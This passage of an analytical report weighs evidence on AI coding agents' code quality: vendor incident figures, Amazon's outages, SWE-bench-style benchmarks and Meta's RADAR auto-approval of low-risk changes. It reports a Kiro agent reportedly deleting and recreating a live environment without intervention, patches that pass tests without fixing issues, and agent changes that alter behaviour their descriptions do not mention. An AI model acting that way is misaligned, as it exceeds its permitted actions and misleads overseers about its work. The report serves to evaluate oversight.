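Cortex's *2026 Benchmark Report* gives a much smaller rise in incidents per pull request, 23.5%. Cortex sells a platform for tracking engineering standards, and uses the report to urge companies to standardise how they use AI. Cortex labels the figures "year-over-year", but they span five quarters, from the third quarter of 2024 to the fourth quarter of 2025. Pull requests per author rose by 20% over the same period, so incidents per author would have risen by about 48%. Comparing two dates cannot separate the effect of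 AI from other changes. Cortex says its evidence is a survey of more than 50 engineering leaders and data from "multiple organizations", but doesn't say how many.

CodeRabbit, which sells automated code review, examined 470 open-source pull requests, 320 with AI as a co-author and 150 apparently by people alone, and sorted the problems in them using its own categories. The AI group averaged 10.83 issues per pull request, about 1.7 times the human group's 6.45, according to B2B News' *CodeRabbit report links AI-generated code to higher error rates* (2025). ITPro's *AI is creating more software flaws* notes that CodeRabbit found it hard to verify who had written the code.

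CodeRabbit's "issues" include maintainability problems as well as logic and security faults. A team can fix an issue before the merge, and many issues would never cause an incident. Counting issues per pull request also makes larger changes look worse. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the median AI-written pull request changed 66 lines, compared with 41 for the others, a ratio of 1.6. If CodeRabbit's two groups differed in size by the same ratio, they would have almost the same rate of issues per line.

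| Source | What it counts | Measured per | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xia and Miller | Lines changed by a later fix | Surviving line, over time | Agents' and people's lines in the same repositories | 1.49 times the human rate |
| He and colleagues | Reverts | Pull request | One company as AI use grew | Slightly down |
| Faros | Incidents | Pull request | Each team's lowest and highest AI use | Up 242.7% |
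| Faros | Incidents | Month | Each team's lowest and highest AI use | Up 57.9% |
| Cortex | Incidents | Pull request | Late 2024 and late 2025 | Up 23.5% |
| CodeRabbit | Issues found in the code | Pull request | AI-co-authored and human pull requests | 1.7 times the human rate |

The vendors' figures all point in the same direction, but they don't corroborate one another because reviewers' objections and incidents are different measures. The denominators also matter, because splitting the same work into smaller pull requests would lower the number of incidents per pull request without making the software more reliable. Of the sources in the table, only Xia and Miller compare agents' and people's code line by line within the same projects, and their ratio of 1.49 is the best available estimate of how much more repair agents' code needs.

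### The Amazon outages

The most widely reported incidents linked to AI tools happened at Amazon. In December 2025, Cost Explorer, a tool customers use to track their spending, went down in part of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. eWeek's *Amazon’s AI-Written Code Keeps Breaking Its Own Website* reports that the outage lasted 13 hours and came after Kiro, an Amazon coding agent, deleted and recreated an environment. The Stack quotes a senior employee who told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent work "without intervention".

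Amazon replied that misconfigured access controls had interrupted one service in one of its 39 regions, and that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same interruption. It nevertheless introduced mandatory peer review for access to production systems.

Code review before a merge would probably not have prevented this incident, because the agent reportedly caused it by deleting a live environment. If the agent had needed a colleague's approval for the deletion, the colleague could have refused. Amazon's new rule adds this kind of check for access to production systems, but it does not require more code review.

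Amazon's retail site had four high-severity incidents in one week in early March 2026, including a six-hour failure that kept shoppers from checking out or seeing prices, according to a Financial Times report cited in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) quotes an internal briefing note that listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the features of a "trend of incidents". Roytburg reports that this reference disappeared from the note before the meeting it was prepared for.

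Amazon disputed the link to AI, saying that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems had let the mistake spread further than they should have.

NDTV gives more detail, relaying Business Insider's account of internal documents. On 2 March, customers saw wrong delivery times at checkout, in a failure that caused about 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders. According to the documents, Amazon's AI assistant Q partly triggered it. On 5 March, a production change deployed without formal documentation and approval led to 6.3 million lost orders.

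If these accounts are all accurate, the outdated wiki page led to the 2 March failure. A reviewer who knew the system well might have recognised that the advice was out of date, but one who checked the change against the same wiki would have approved it. Bacchelli and Bird found that familiarity with the code determines what reviewers catch, so approval from a second reviewer who was also unfamiliar with the system would have added little.

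The 5 March failure is a stronger argument for an enforced merge gate, because the change bypassed the approval process entirely. The published accounts do not describe the fault, so it is unknown whether a reviewer would have spotted it. Business Insider's *Millions of lost orders, website errors, and 'sharp edges'* lists bypassed authorisation among the causes of Amazon's incidents since the third quarter of 2025, along with data corruption and weak safeguards in the systems that control other systems. Amazon says AI did not write the 5 March change, so the failure is evidence about skipping approval in general rather than about agents.

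Accounts of Amazon's response also differ. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* reports that junior and mid-level engineers now need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon told Fortune (2026) that this approval is not required. NDTV describes a broader, temporary rule that required engineers, for 90 days, to get two people to review any change to about 335 critical systems, document the change, and put it through automated reliability checks. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge, called this "controlled friction".

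These statements can be compatible. Amazon denied adding approval requirements for engineers who work with AI tools, and a rule for critical systems would apply to every engineer. On that reading, Amazon did add human review after the outages, but required it because of the system's importance, regardless of who or what wrote the code. Treadwell also promised longer-term safeguards, some using fixed rules and others using AI agents, so the company did not present the extra reviewers as permanent.

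### Attributing an incident to AI

Whether the wiki incident counts as caused by AI depends on the definition. Amazon emphasises that AI wrote none of the code involved. Last Week in AWS, a newsletter about Amazon's cloud, mocked that distinction because the tool's advice still helped to cause the failure. The reported Kiro outage fits neither description neatly, since an agent took an action and there may have been no faulty code.

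Secondhand accounts can present such a dispute as fact. The OECD's *AI-Assisted Code Changes Cause Major Outages at Amazon* (2026), an entry in its database of AI incidents, includes an AI-generated summary that attributes the outages to inadequate review of AI-generated code and lists AWS services among those affected. Amazon denies both points, and the published details do not establish that anyone had reviewed AI-generated code badly. A researcher counting entries in the database would still record a failure of code review.

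Even with an agreed definition, a list of incidents does not show whether AI made them more frequent. Engineers followed outdated instructions before AI tools existed. In The Register's *Amazon insists AI coding isn't source of outages*, Amazon said it had seen no compelling evidence that incidents were more frequent with AI tools, but it supplied no data that outsiders could check.

Counting the incidents that involve AI-written code would not show whether that code is riskier either. By the end of the study by He and colleagues, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored. If those changes were as risky as the rest, about nine in ten incidents caused by new code would still come from them. Comparison with developers who don't use AI is also becoming impractical. DX (2026), another company that sells measurements of developer productivity, no longer considers it a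 viable benchmark because 93% of developers in its industry data have adopted AI.

Meta's incident rates and the Claude Code team's revert rate are weak evidence of what human review adds, because both companies waive human approval for changes that look safe. A company could avoid this problem by randomly assigning low-risk agent changes to either a human reviewer or the automated checks alone, then counting the faults that reached users from each group. None of the studies or vendor reports on merged code described above made this comparison.

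## Why benchmarks that only run tests miss maintainability

Code can run for years without causing an incident and still be slow and risky to change. The benchmarks that AI companies usually quote for their coding agents cannot detect this, because they run tests on each change once and then discard it.

### How SWE-bench scores a patch

Most of these benchmarks follow the design of *SWE-bench*, which Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built from the histories of 12 popular Python projects. They started with about 90,000 pull requests and kept 2,294 merged ones that resolved an issue (a bug report or feature request), changed the project's tests, and made at least one failing test pass.

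Each pull request became a task. The agent receives the text of the issue and a copy of the repository from just before the real fix, then edits the code to resolve the issue. It doesn't have access to the tests that came with the real fix. A scoring program applies the agent's edits, known as a patch, and runs those tests along with others (a median of 51 per task) that check whether existing features still work. The task counts as resolved only if every test passes. The next task starts from a fresh copy of a repository, so the agent never has to work on code it wrote for a previous task.

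In 2023 the best model resolved 1.96% of the tasks, and by late 2025 the top agents on the public leaderboard resolved more than 70%. Monperrus cites this rise as evidence that agents can replace human reviewers.

The score has known faults even as a measure of correctness. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI stopped recommending this widely used subset of 500 tasks because models may have seen the tasks or their solutions in training (contamination). It recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, which scores patches in the same way. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* adds that tests can be too strict, since developers wrote them to check one particular fix and a different valid fix may fail them. Maintainability raises the opposite problem, because a patch can pass the tests even though a careful colleague would send it back.

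### What a pass leaves out

Suppose the online shop's code already has a function that formats dates for the order page. Two agents are each assigned to add delivery dates in five more places: the spreadsheet, the confirmation email, the invoice, the packing slip and the courier's label. One calls the existing function in all five. The other copies the function's eight lines into each. The tests check that every document has the right date, so both patches pass and receive the same score.

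A year later the shop starts selling abroad and has to write months as words, because customers in different countries read 3/4 as different days. This takes one edit with the first patch and six with the second, where someone has to find and change the original and all five copies. If each edit has a 5% chance of going wrong or being forgotten, independently of the others, the chance of at least one error is 5% for the first patch and 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%, for the second. After three such changes, the chances are 14% and 60%.

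A mistake in the shared function would appear in every document, so somebody would soon notice it. But if someone forgot to update the copy for the courier's label, only that label would keep the old format, and its test would still pass because it checks for that format.

The 5% figure is invented, and copying is not always worse. If the courier later requires its own date format, a separate copy is easier to change than a function that five other documents share. The better patch depends on how the shop expects its software to develop, which the tests don't check. They also don't check whether the code is where colleagues would look for it, or whether its names make sense to them.

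Tests also miss behaviour that nobody thought to test. Qi and colleagues examined 30 merged pull requests in which agents had tried to make code faster. Using additional tests generated for the changed lines, they found that 14 of the 30 also changed the code's behaviour in a way the description didn't mention. Eight made the code slower on at least one of three workload sizes.

### Maintainers' verdicts on patches that passed

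METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, had four project maintainers (the people who decide what to merge) judge agents' patches for *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). The maintainers, from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, reviewed 296 patches for 95 of the 500 tasks in the subset that OpenAI later abandoned. The patches came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Opus, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

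The maintainers worked in GitHub as usual, without knowing whether an agent or a person had written a patch. CI could not run on such old versions of the code, so METR told the maintainers that the patches had passed automated tests. It also asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents.

Reviewers' standards vary, so METR mixed in 47 of the original human fixes that the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR used that figure as the baseline, so if maintainers accepted 34% of a model's patches, the model's adjusted score would be 34 ÷ 68, or 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below the rate at which the models passed the tests, and they would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points.

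The maintainers rejected patches that didn't resolve the issue, broke other code, or were poor quality, for example because they were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Some patches had passed the tests without fixing the issue, so the result doesn't reflect maintainability alone. Maintainers accepted Claude 4 Opus's patches only slightly more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but more of its failures were due to quality alone. Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved mainly on quality, and GPT-5 was substantially weaker than Anthropic's models in that area.

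METR expects that better prompting could solve many of the quality problems, and it does not conclude that agents are incapable of meeting maintainers' standards. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas developers usually revise their work after review. The human fixes had already gone through that process, and the maintainers may have recognised some of them. The gap also varied widely, from 18 points in scikit-learn to 43 in pytest.

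There is less evidence on newer models. In June 2026 Cognition, the company behind Devin, published a benchmark that scores whether maintainers would merge a patch. According to *FrontierCode* (2026), by the software vendor Hyrax, more than 20 maintainers from 36 repositories helped build the benchmark, and the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 13.4% on the hardest subset. Hyrax presents this as 86.6% of AI pull requests failing to meet the standard for merging. But the figure covers only the hardest tasks, so it cannot show whether the gap that METR measured has narrowed.

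### Making agents build on earlier changes

Another way to measure maintainability is to have an agent change the same code again. For *ChainSWE*, Jin, Tung and colleagues (2026) arranged 304 SWE-bench-style tasks into 100 chains, in which successive bug fixes touch the same parts of a project. The agent starts each task from a repository with either the developers' real fixes for the earlier bugs or the agent's own fixes, depending on the condition.

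Across seven models, agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when they built on developers' fixes and 36.5% when they built on their own. Keeping the record of their earlier work in view raised the second figure only to 36.9%. For two of the strongest models tested, the success rates at each position in a chain of three were as follows:

| Model | Who wrote the earlier fixes | First bug | Second bug | Third bug |
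|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Developers | 61.2% | 70.4% | 75.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | The agent | 62.5% | 40.5% | 28.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Developers | 60.0% | 68.0% | 72.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | The agent | 60.0% | 38.0% | 24.0% |

Much of this fall comes from earlier fixes that were wrong or incomplete, rather than from untidy code. About 40% of first fixes failed, so the agent started the second task from a repository that still contained the first bug. In one chain, the developers had changed five files, but the agent changed only the two named in the issue, and a later test failed because the other changes were missing.

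The share of chains in which every fix passed is more informative about maintainability, because in those chains the agent built only on patches that had passed their tests. That share was 20.0% when the agent built on developers' earlier fixes and 17.0% when it built on its own. Jin and colleagues consider this measure less diagnostic, since one failed fix makes the whole chain count as a failure. Still, the small difference suggests that an agent can usually build the next fix or two on patches that pass. Nearly all the chains had only three bugs, too few to reveal problems that build up over dozens of changes.

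For *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026), Patel, Hou and colleagues took 1,377 benchmark tasks, removed the bodies of the relevant functions and had an agent rewrite them, keeping only versions that passed all the tests for existing behaviour. An agent then attempted each original task twice, once on the developers' code and once on the rewritten version.

In 12 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, agents did worse when they built on agents' code than when they built on developers' code. They did better in three and equally well in one. The largest drop was 13.1 percentage points. On average, the drop was 4 points for bug fixes and 8 for refactoring. The four models, which included Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, each ran only once per task and condition, so some of the differences are due to chance. The models may also have seen the developers' code in training, which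 would make it easier to build on.

Differences in how the inherited code handled errors and invalid input predicted which version would cause trouble, while standard measures of its length and complexity did not. For example, if the developers' function raised an error when a value was missing, an agent's version might continue with an empty value. The existing tests didn't cover the difference, but a later change could depend on it.

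Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested agents on longer stretches of work in *SWE-CI*. Each of their 100 tasks covers part of a real project's history, averaging 233 days and 71 commits. One agent studies the failing tests and writes up to five requirements, a second agent implements them, and the cycle repeats up to 20 times.

The score after each round is the share of the gap in passing tests between the starting code and the developers' later version that the agent has closed. If the starting code passes 100 tests, the developers' version passes 150 and the agent's passes 130, the score is 30 ÷ 50, or 0.6. If the agent's version passes only 90, the loss is divided by the original 100, so the score is −10 ÷ 100, or −0.1. The overall score averages the rounds and can give later ones more weight, which penalises shortcuts that make later work harder.

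Most of the 20 models got through fewer than a quarter of the tasks without breaking a test that had passed before. Only two, both versions of Claude Opus, did so in more than half. Where agents succeeded, the code from 15 of the models followed surface conventions such as naming and line length better than the developers' code. The code from all 20 scored worse than the developers' on a maintainability index that accounts for complexity.

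In benchmarks built from existing projects, agents don't have to deal with the consequences of their own early designs, as Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) point out in *SlopCodeBench*. In their benchmark, agents write 36 programs from scratch and extend them over 196 stages in total. One program searches Python code at first and later has to handle five more languages, so an agent that wrote everything around Python has to redo much of its work. The instructions describe only what the program should do, and the agent never sees the tests.

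A stage counts as solved only if the program passes all its tests, including those from earlier stages. The best of 15 models, GPT-5.5, solved 14.8% of the stages, or 28.1% without the earlier stages' tests. No model solved every stage of any program.

Orlanski and colleagues also measured what they call erosion, the concentration of complexity in a few large functions. A function's weight is the number of independent paths through it times the square root of its length in lines. Erosion is the share of the total weight in functions with more than ten paths. Suppose a program has ten small functions, each with 4 paths and 16 lines, and one large function with 16 paths and 100 lines. The small functions weigh 16 each, or 160 together, and the large one also weighs 160, so erosion is 50%.

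Erosion averaged 68% in the agents' programs and 34% in 473 Python repositories written mostly by people. It rose during 77% of the agents' runs and 53% of the repositories' histories. The comparison is rough because each stage of an agent's run adds a whole feature, while a commit to a repository may change a single line.

Telling the agents to avoid common kinds of bad code reduced erosion. GPT-5.5's erosion fell from 49% to 21%, below the average for the human repositories, but the share of stages it solved also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. In most cases the code still deteriorated from stage to stage.

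### Projects that adopted Cursor

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) examined 806 public GitHub repositories that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in coding agent. The study dated each adoption by when a Cursor configuration file first appeared. Most projects adopted Cursor between August 2024 and March 2025, and the measurements run to August 2025. Cursor introduced its agent features in November 2024 and made them the default in February 2025, so the study covers an early generation of these tools.

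He and colleagues matched the projects with 1,380 similar ones that had not adopted Cursor and compared how the two groups changed. If warnings rose by 10% in the comparison group and 40% among adopters, for instance, they would attribute only the additional rise to Cursor. This assumes that the two groups would have changed in parallel without Cursor, which is consistent with their trends before adoption.

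In the first month after adoption, projects added three to five times as many lines of code as expected, but the gain disappeared after two months. Warnings from automated code analysis rose by 30% and total complexity by about 42%, and both stayed high. Duplication showed no clear change.

Much of the rise is due to the amount of code, since a larger codebase has more warnings and more total complexity. After adjusting for size, the researchers found no significant effect on warnings, but complexity was still about 9% higher than in comparable projects, which is the better estimate of how much more complicated the code itself became.

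The added complexity probably doesn't explain why the gain in speed vanished, since complexity would have to roughly triple to cancel the gain, by the paper's estimate. The researchers think it plausible that many developers grew frustrated with Cursor and used it less. They also caution that later tools may perform better, and that companies with mandatory quality checks may avoid some of the deterioration.

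### The argument that untidy code has become cheap

Untidy code used to make a lot of work because people had to read and change it by hand. If an agent can find all six copies of the date function in seconds, the copies matter less. If it can restructure a program overnight or rewrite it from scratch, a bad design need not last. On this view, insisting on tidy code during review no longer saves people much work.

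In the date example, if an agent gets each edit wrong only 0.5% of the time, the combined risk across six copies is about 3%. That is lower than the 5% risk that a less reliable developer runs with a single shared function. Whether the combined risk falls depends on whether agents' reliability improves faster than the number of places they have to change grows.

Some evidence supports the argument. Chen and colleagues found that each company's newer models scored higher than its older ones, with the largest gains among models released in 2026. Patel and colleagues found that conventional complexity measures did not predict agents' failures, which suggests that agents may be able to work with some code that people find hard to read. Computing costs are also low. In the tests by Orlanski and colleagues, the average cost of a stage more than doubled between the start and end of a program, but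 even the most expensive model averaged only about $3 a stage.

In ChainSWE's simplest set-up, Claude Opus 4.7 fixed 40.5% of the bugs when it built on its own earlier fixes, slightly fewer than the 43.0% fixed by the older Opus 4.5. Better models have since replaced both, but these results give no reason to assume that a model's skill at single tasks carries over to long series of them.

Rewriting a program also requires knowing what the old one did. Tests and specifications record only part of that, and the unmentioned changes that Qi and colleagues found show how easily the rest can shift. The shop's accountant may have a spreadsheet that relies on the exact layout of the download, which nobody wrote down. Thorough tests and specifications therefore become more valuable when rewriting is easy.

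Extending the experiment by Patel and colleagues could test the argument. Current agents would make the same 20 or 30 successive changes to several versions of a program: one that developers wrote, one that agents wrote, one that an agent tidied after every change, and one that an agent rewrote from its specification each time. Researchers would use tests that no agent had seen to count faults, and would add up the computing costs and any human time. If the untidied agent-written version did as well as the others, untidy code would no longer be much of a problem for agents. It could still be a problem for people who have to step in when an agent fails. Patel and colleagues did not test how well people build on agents' code, because recruiting enough developers was impractical.

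### Whether reviewers protect maintainability in practice

Even if maintainability still matters, human review helps only if reviewers notice problems and get them fixed. Reviewers do try to do this. In the Microsoft studies, which predate coding agents, they made more comments about improving the code than about defects. METR's maintainers also objected to the quality of patches that had passed every test.

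METR, however, paid the maintainers by the hour, with a bonus if their peers rated their reviews highly, so they had more reason to spend time on each review than a developer facing a queue of agents' pull requests. The maintainers also rejected about a third of the human-written fixes that their own projects had already merged, so some of their objections probably reflected personal taste.

Evidence from ordinary projects is weaker. The link that Xia and Miller found between unreviewed merging and later maintenance may be a selection effect, and the Cursor study did not measure review. Adding a human-reviewed version to the experiment above would show directly whether reviewers' comments made later changes easier.

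Whether a reviewer catches duplication also depends on how much of it they can see at once. Even a newcomer will spot five copies of the date function in one pull request. But if the copies arrive in five pull requests over a year, each looks reasonable by itself, and only someone who remembers the original function will object. Software can search for identical code, but someone still has to decide whether the courier's label and the invoice should follow the same rule.

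## Meta's automatic approval of low-risk changes

Meta uses software to decide which code changes can skip human review. Over one year, the changes people landed there roughly doubled in size, and each developer produced 51% more changes a month, mostly because of coding agents. A shrinking share of changes got a review within 24 hours, and some large groups had thousands waiting. Meta's engineers describe their response, RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*. RADAR looks for changes unlikely to cause trouble, lets them land without a human reviewer, and leaves the rest to people.

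### From submission to landing

RADAR first identifies who or what wrote a change, because each kind of author has its own rules. One kind is the deterministic codemod, a script that makes the same mechanical edit wherever it applies. People approve the script once, and its changes then skip the risk score and the AI review. Other codemods use a language model, so their output varies and RADAR checks each change separately.

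The deletion might also come from RACER, Meta's agent for routine maintenance. RACER works from runbooks, each a prepared prompt for one type of task, such as removing dead code. At the time of the study, it landed about 3,000 changes a week, 59% of them without human revisions.

A runbook qualifies only if, over the previous 60 days, it has had no production incidents, few reverts, few rejections by people, and at least a minimum number of landed changes. Meta doesn't publish that minimum, which matters because a short record without incidents is weak evidence that a runbook is safe. A runbook that has landed 500 changes without an incident could still have a true incident rate of up to about 0.6% (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval), more than three times the 0.17% average in Meta's 2023 data. It would take about 1,760 incident-free changes to show with the same confidence that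 the runbook is no worse than average. Meta also limits how many changes a runbook can land each day, and it permanently blocks some runbooks that have caused incidents or that work on sensitive areas.

When a person submits the change, RADAR checks the author's role and experience, and whether the author belongs to an on-call rotation, the group that responds when the software fails. It excludes drafts, previously rejected changes, and changes with unacceptable CI results. A "human-authored" change is one that a person submits, even if an agent wrote it, so RADAR could waive review of code that no person has read.

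RADAR never automatically approves open-source code, code that requires additional reviews, or code covered by the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the US law on corporate financial reporting. People review these changes instead. RADAR also excludes runbooks with words such as "test" in their names, so that bots don't alter the test infrastructure unsupervised. For changes written by people, it has further lists of forbidden files and phrases.

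A change that meets these rules then receives a Diff Risk Score, a prediction of how likely it is to cause a production incident. The thresholds are percentiles, so a threshold of 20% admits only the 20% of changes with the lowest predicted risk.

| Author of the change | Risk score must be among | AI review of each change | Record or vetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic codemod | No threshold | No | People approve the script |
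| AI codemod | Safest 20% | Yes | People approve the configuration |
| RACER runbook on the approved list | Safest 50% | Yes | Clean 60-day record |
| Other RACER runbook | Safest 20% | Yes | Clean 60-day record |
| Person | Safest 5% by default | Yes | Role, experience and on-call duty |

Organisations within Meta can set their own thresholds. One has relaxed its threshold for bots so far that the score has almost no effect and the AI reviewer makes the decision.

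The AI reviewer is a language model that reads the code and sorts each edit into predefined categories. Safe categories include dead code removal, formatting, documentation, added tests and refactoring. Signs of risk include logic errors, security holes, slow code and large structural changes. A change passes only if the model reports a confidence of at least 8 out of 10 and finds no signs of risk. Meta's description is inconsistent about whether changes that add new behaviour can pass. In one passage every edit must belong to a safe category, but in another the model may also pass functional changes that it considers correct and low-risk. Meta also does not report how often changes that scored 8 or more turned out to be faulty.

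Meta lists deterministic validation as a final layer, but gives few details beyond the CI requirement. An approved bot change then waits for a set time before it lands, and a person can reject it during the delay. If the change fails at any stage, it goes to ordinary human review.

### Deferred review and full waiver

For changes written by people, RADAR first decides whether the author may land the change immediately and have a colleague review it afterwards. It then applies stricter criteria, which Meta does not publish, to decide whether to waive the later review. Authors can always choose to wait for a human reviewer before landing the change.

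A reviewer who reads a change after it is merged can't keep a fault out of the codebase and has less influence over the author. Before a merge, the author needs the reviewer's approval and so has a reason to answer questions. Afterwards, the change already works and both people have other things to do. Meta does not report how many deferred reviews took place, how long they took, or how many led to a correction, so it is unclear whether reviewers read these changes carefully or at all. A team that cannot complete all its deferred reviews could instead read a random sample of merged changes.

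### How the risk score works

Meta developed the Diff Risk Score to replace code freezes, periods such as the Black Friday shopping weekend when developers could not land changes. Release engineers originally decided which changes to hold back. Experts later listed risky parts of the codebase, but under that system any change to a listed file counted as risky, even a corrected comment.

Meta then put its first model into production, a logistic regression that used about a dozen measurements, including how many files a change touched, whether those files had been involved in earlier incidents, and how many changes the author had landed. In *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*, Abreu, Murali and colleagues (2024) compared it with language models that read the change itself. They gave a language model the title, test plan and code of past changes, each followed by a 1 if the change had caused a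 serious incident and a 0 if it had not. A new change's risk score is the probability that the model assigns to a 1.

They tested the models on 181,052 later changes from one organisation within Meta, of which 305 had caused incidents. Holding back a random 10% of changes would catch about 10% of those 305. The 10% that the best language model rated riskiest included 42.3% of them, compared with 27.9% for the logistic regression. The data on which changes caused incidents is unusually reliable because Meta's specialists trace each incident to its cause, whereas most other research infers the faulty change from the later fix.

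The score let developers keep working during periods when Meta would once have frozen code changes. During one partner event in 2024, they landed more than 10,000 changes that a freeze would have stopped. Meta (2025) reported "minimal production impact" from these changes. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (2026) describes a similar move from freezes to risk management at an unnamed large company.

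Using the score to waive review is a bigger step than using it during a freeze. The model was trained on changes that had gone through peer review, so a low score means that similar changes rarely caused incidents after a person had reviewed them. Suppose Meta's reviewers often noticed when a configuration clean-up removed a setting still in use, and had the author restore it. The versions that landed would be harmless, and the model would learn that such clean-ups are safe. Without review, these clean-ups might cause more incidents.

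### The results and the selection effect

By the end of the study, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and landed 331,720 of them, and it was reviewing about 25,000 a day. Its changes had one third the revert rate of other changes and one fiftieth the rate of production incidents. These differences are too large to plausibly be due to chance, but they could be due to selection, since RADAR approves only changes it rates as low-risk.

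Meta's engineers illustrate the score's accuracy with a model that flags 10% of changes, including 60% of those that cause incidents. If 100 of 10,000 changes cause incidents, the 1,000 flagged changes include 60 of them, a rate of 6%, and the other 9,000 include 40, a rate of 0.44%. The flagged changes cause incidents about 13.5 times as often as the others, even though both groups have had the same review.

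If the company stopped reviewing the unflagged changes and their incident rate tripled to 1.33%, that rate would still be less than a quarter of the flagged group's. The company could therefore report an impressive ratio between the two rates even though 80 more changes caused incidents than before.

The same calculation works for the results that Abreu and colleagues published:

| Changes flagged as riskiest | Share of incidents they caused | Incident rate of the other changes, relative to the flagged ones |
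|---|---|---|
| 5% | 26.2% | 1/6.7 |
| 10% | 42.3% | 1/6.6 |
| 50% | 88.5% | 1/7.7 |
| 10% (example in the RADAR paper) | 60% | 1/13.5 |

The 50% row matches RADAR's loosest threshold for bots. But RADAR handles only some of the safest half of changes, so many safe changes remain in the comparison group and lower its incident rate. If RADAR handled so few changes that the comparison group resembled Meta's changes as a whole, the ratio would be about 1/4.3. At this threshold, the score alone would therefore produce a ratio between about 1/4 and 1/8, far above 1/50.

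The other filters could plausibly account for the rest. RADAR favours edits such as dead code removal and documentation, excludes sensitive code, and applies much stricter thresholds to changes written by people. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* describes RADAR's changes as "qualitatively different from the typical human-reviewed diff". Isolating the effect of removing human review would require the incident rate for the same kinds of change when people still reviewed them, which Meta has not published.

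RADAR may also affect the incident rate of the human-reviewed changes it is compared with. As it takes over easy changes, those left for people become riskier on average, which raises their incident rate even if the reviewers are as careful as before. But reviewers with shorter queues might read risky changes more closely and prevent more incidents, a benefit of RADAR that would make the published ratio look worse.

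Total incidents can also rise even when the rate per change is low. *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026), a Reuters investigation, reports that Meta's internal data cast doubt on the productivity gains it had hoped to get from agents. According to TechSpot's summary of the investigation, changes to internal platforms and infrastructure rose by 220% in a year, while major technical and security incidents rose by 40%. If both figures covered the same systems, incidents per change would have fallen by more than half. Neither report attributes the additional incidents to RADAR.

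### Denominators and a footnote

Meta calculates RADAR's revert and incident rates per change reviewed, including the 203,570 changes that RADAR reviewed but did not land. Presumably, some of those landed after human review and others never landed, so could not have caused an incident.

If every incident and revert came from the 331,720 changes that RADAR landed, the rates per landed change would be 1.6 times as high. The incident ratio would be about 1/31 instead of 1/50, and the revert ratio would be slightly more than one half instead of one third. Meta doesn't define the denominator for the other changes. If it also includes changes that never landed, this correction would be smaller.

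A footnote may offer better evidence about human review. Experts examined all the incidents, and "none were deemed to have been detected by a human reviewer". The engineers probably mean that a reviewer would not have caught any of the faults, since the literal claim is trivially true of changes that no human reviewed. If so, the judgement addresses the right question, and it avoids the selection effect because it doesn't compare two groups.

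The strength of this evidence depends on how many incidents there were, which Meta does not disclose. If other changes caused incidents at the 2023 rate of 0.17%, one fiftieth of that rate across 535,290 reviews would give about 18 incidents. Even if none of those 18 was found to be preventable, reviewers might still be able to prevent up to 15% of such incidents.

The experts also knew what had gone wrong, and Meta doesn't describe how they decided what a reviewer would have noticed. Meta could test their judgement by mixing the faulty changes with harmless ones and giving the whole set to reviewers who don't know the outcomes. Reviewers can prevent an incident without spotting the fault, for example by asking the author to put a change behind a flag. The footnote does not cover reverts or the smaller faults that developers repaired without declaring an incident.

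### The looser threshold and the faster landing

During the rollout, Meta relaxed a risk threshold from the 25th to the 50th percentile, doubling the share of changes whose scores could qualify. It reports that RADAR's approval rate reached 60.31% afterwards and that safety remained stable. But it doesn't give the earlier approval rate, so the size of the increase is unknown.

The evidence that safety stayed stable is weaker still. Meta cites the same ratios of one third and one fiftieth, calculated over all 535,290 reviews, without separating reviews from before and after eligibility expanded. If three quarters of the reviews came before the expansion and the incident rate then doubled, the overall rate would be only a quarter higher than the original rate. A real test would compare incident rates for changes scoring between the 25th and 50th percentiles before and after they became eligible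 for approval without human review.

Meta also claims that RADAR reduced the median time to close a change by "over 330%", but a duration cannot fall by more than 100%. DX interprets the figure as 3.3 times faster, which is a reduction of about 70%. If people's changes took 10 hours, RADAR's would take about 3.

On that reading, faster review seems to explain only a small part of the difference, because the median time that changes spent waiting for and undergoing review was just 35% lower. In the 10-hour example, review could have taken at most 4.6 of the original hours, because 65% of that time has to fit within the new total of 3 hours. Faster review would then account for at most 1.6 of the 7 hours saved. Medians don't add up as neatly as averages, but most of the difference probably comes from other parts of the process. One likely reason is that RADAR's changes were simpler and needed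 fewer revisions.

Meta's engineers acknowledge many of these weaknesses. They note that they did not assign changes to RADAR at random, that eligibility rules and AI models changed during the rollout, and that incidents can be hard to trace when several changes land close together. They also concede that their volume figures don't measure "the marginal value of replaced reviews", which a company needs to know when deciding whether to drop those reviews.

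### Risk thresholds outside Meta

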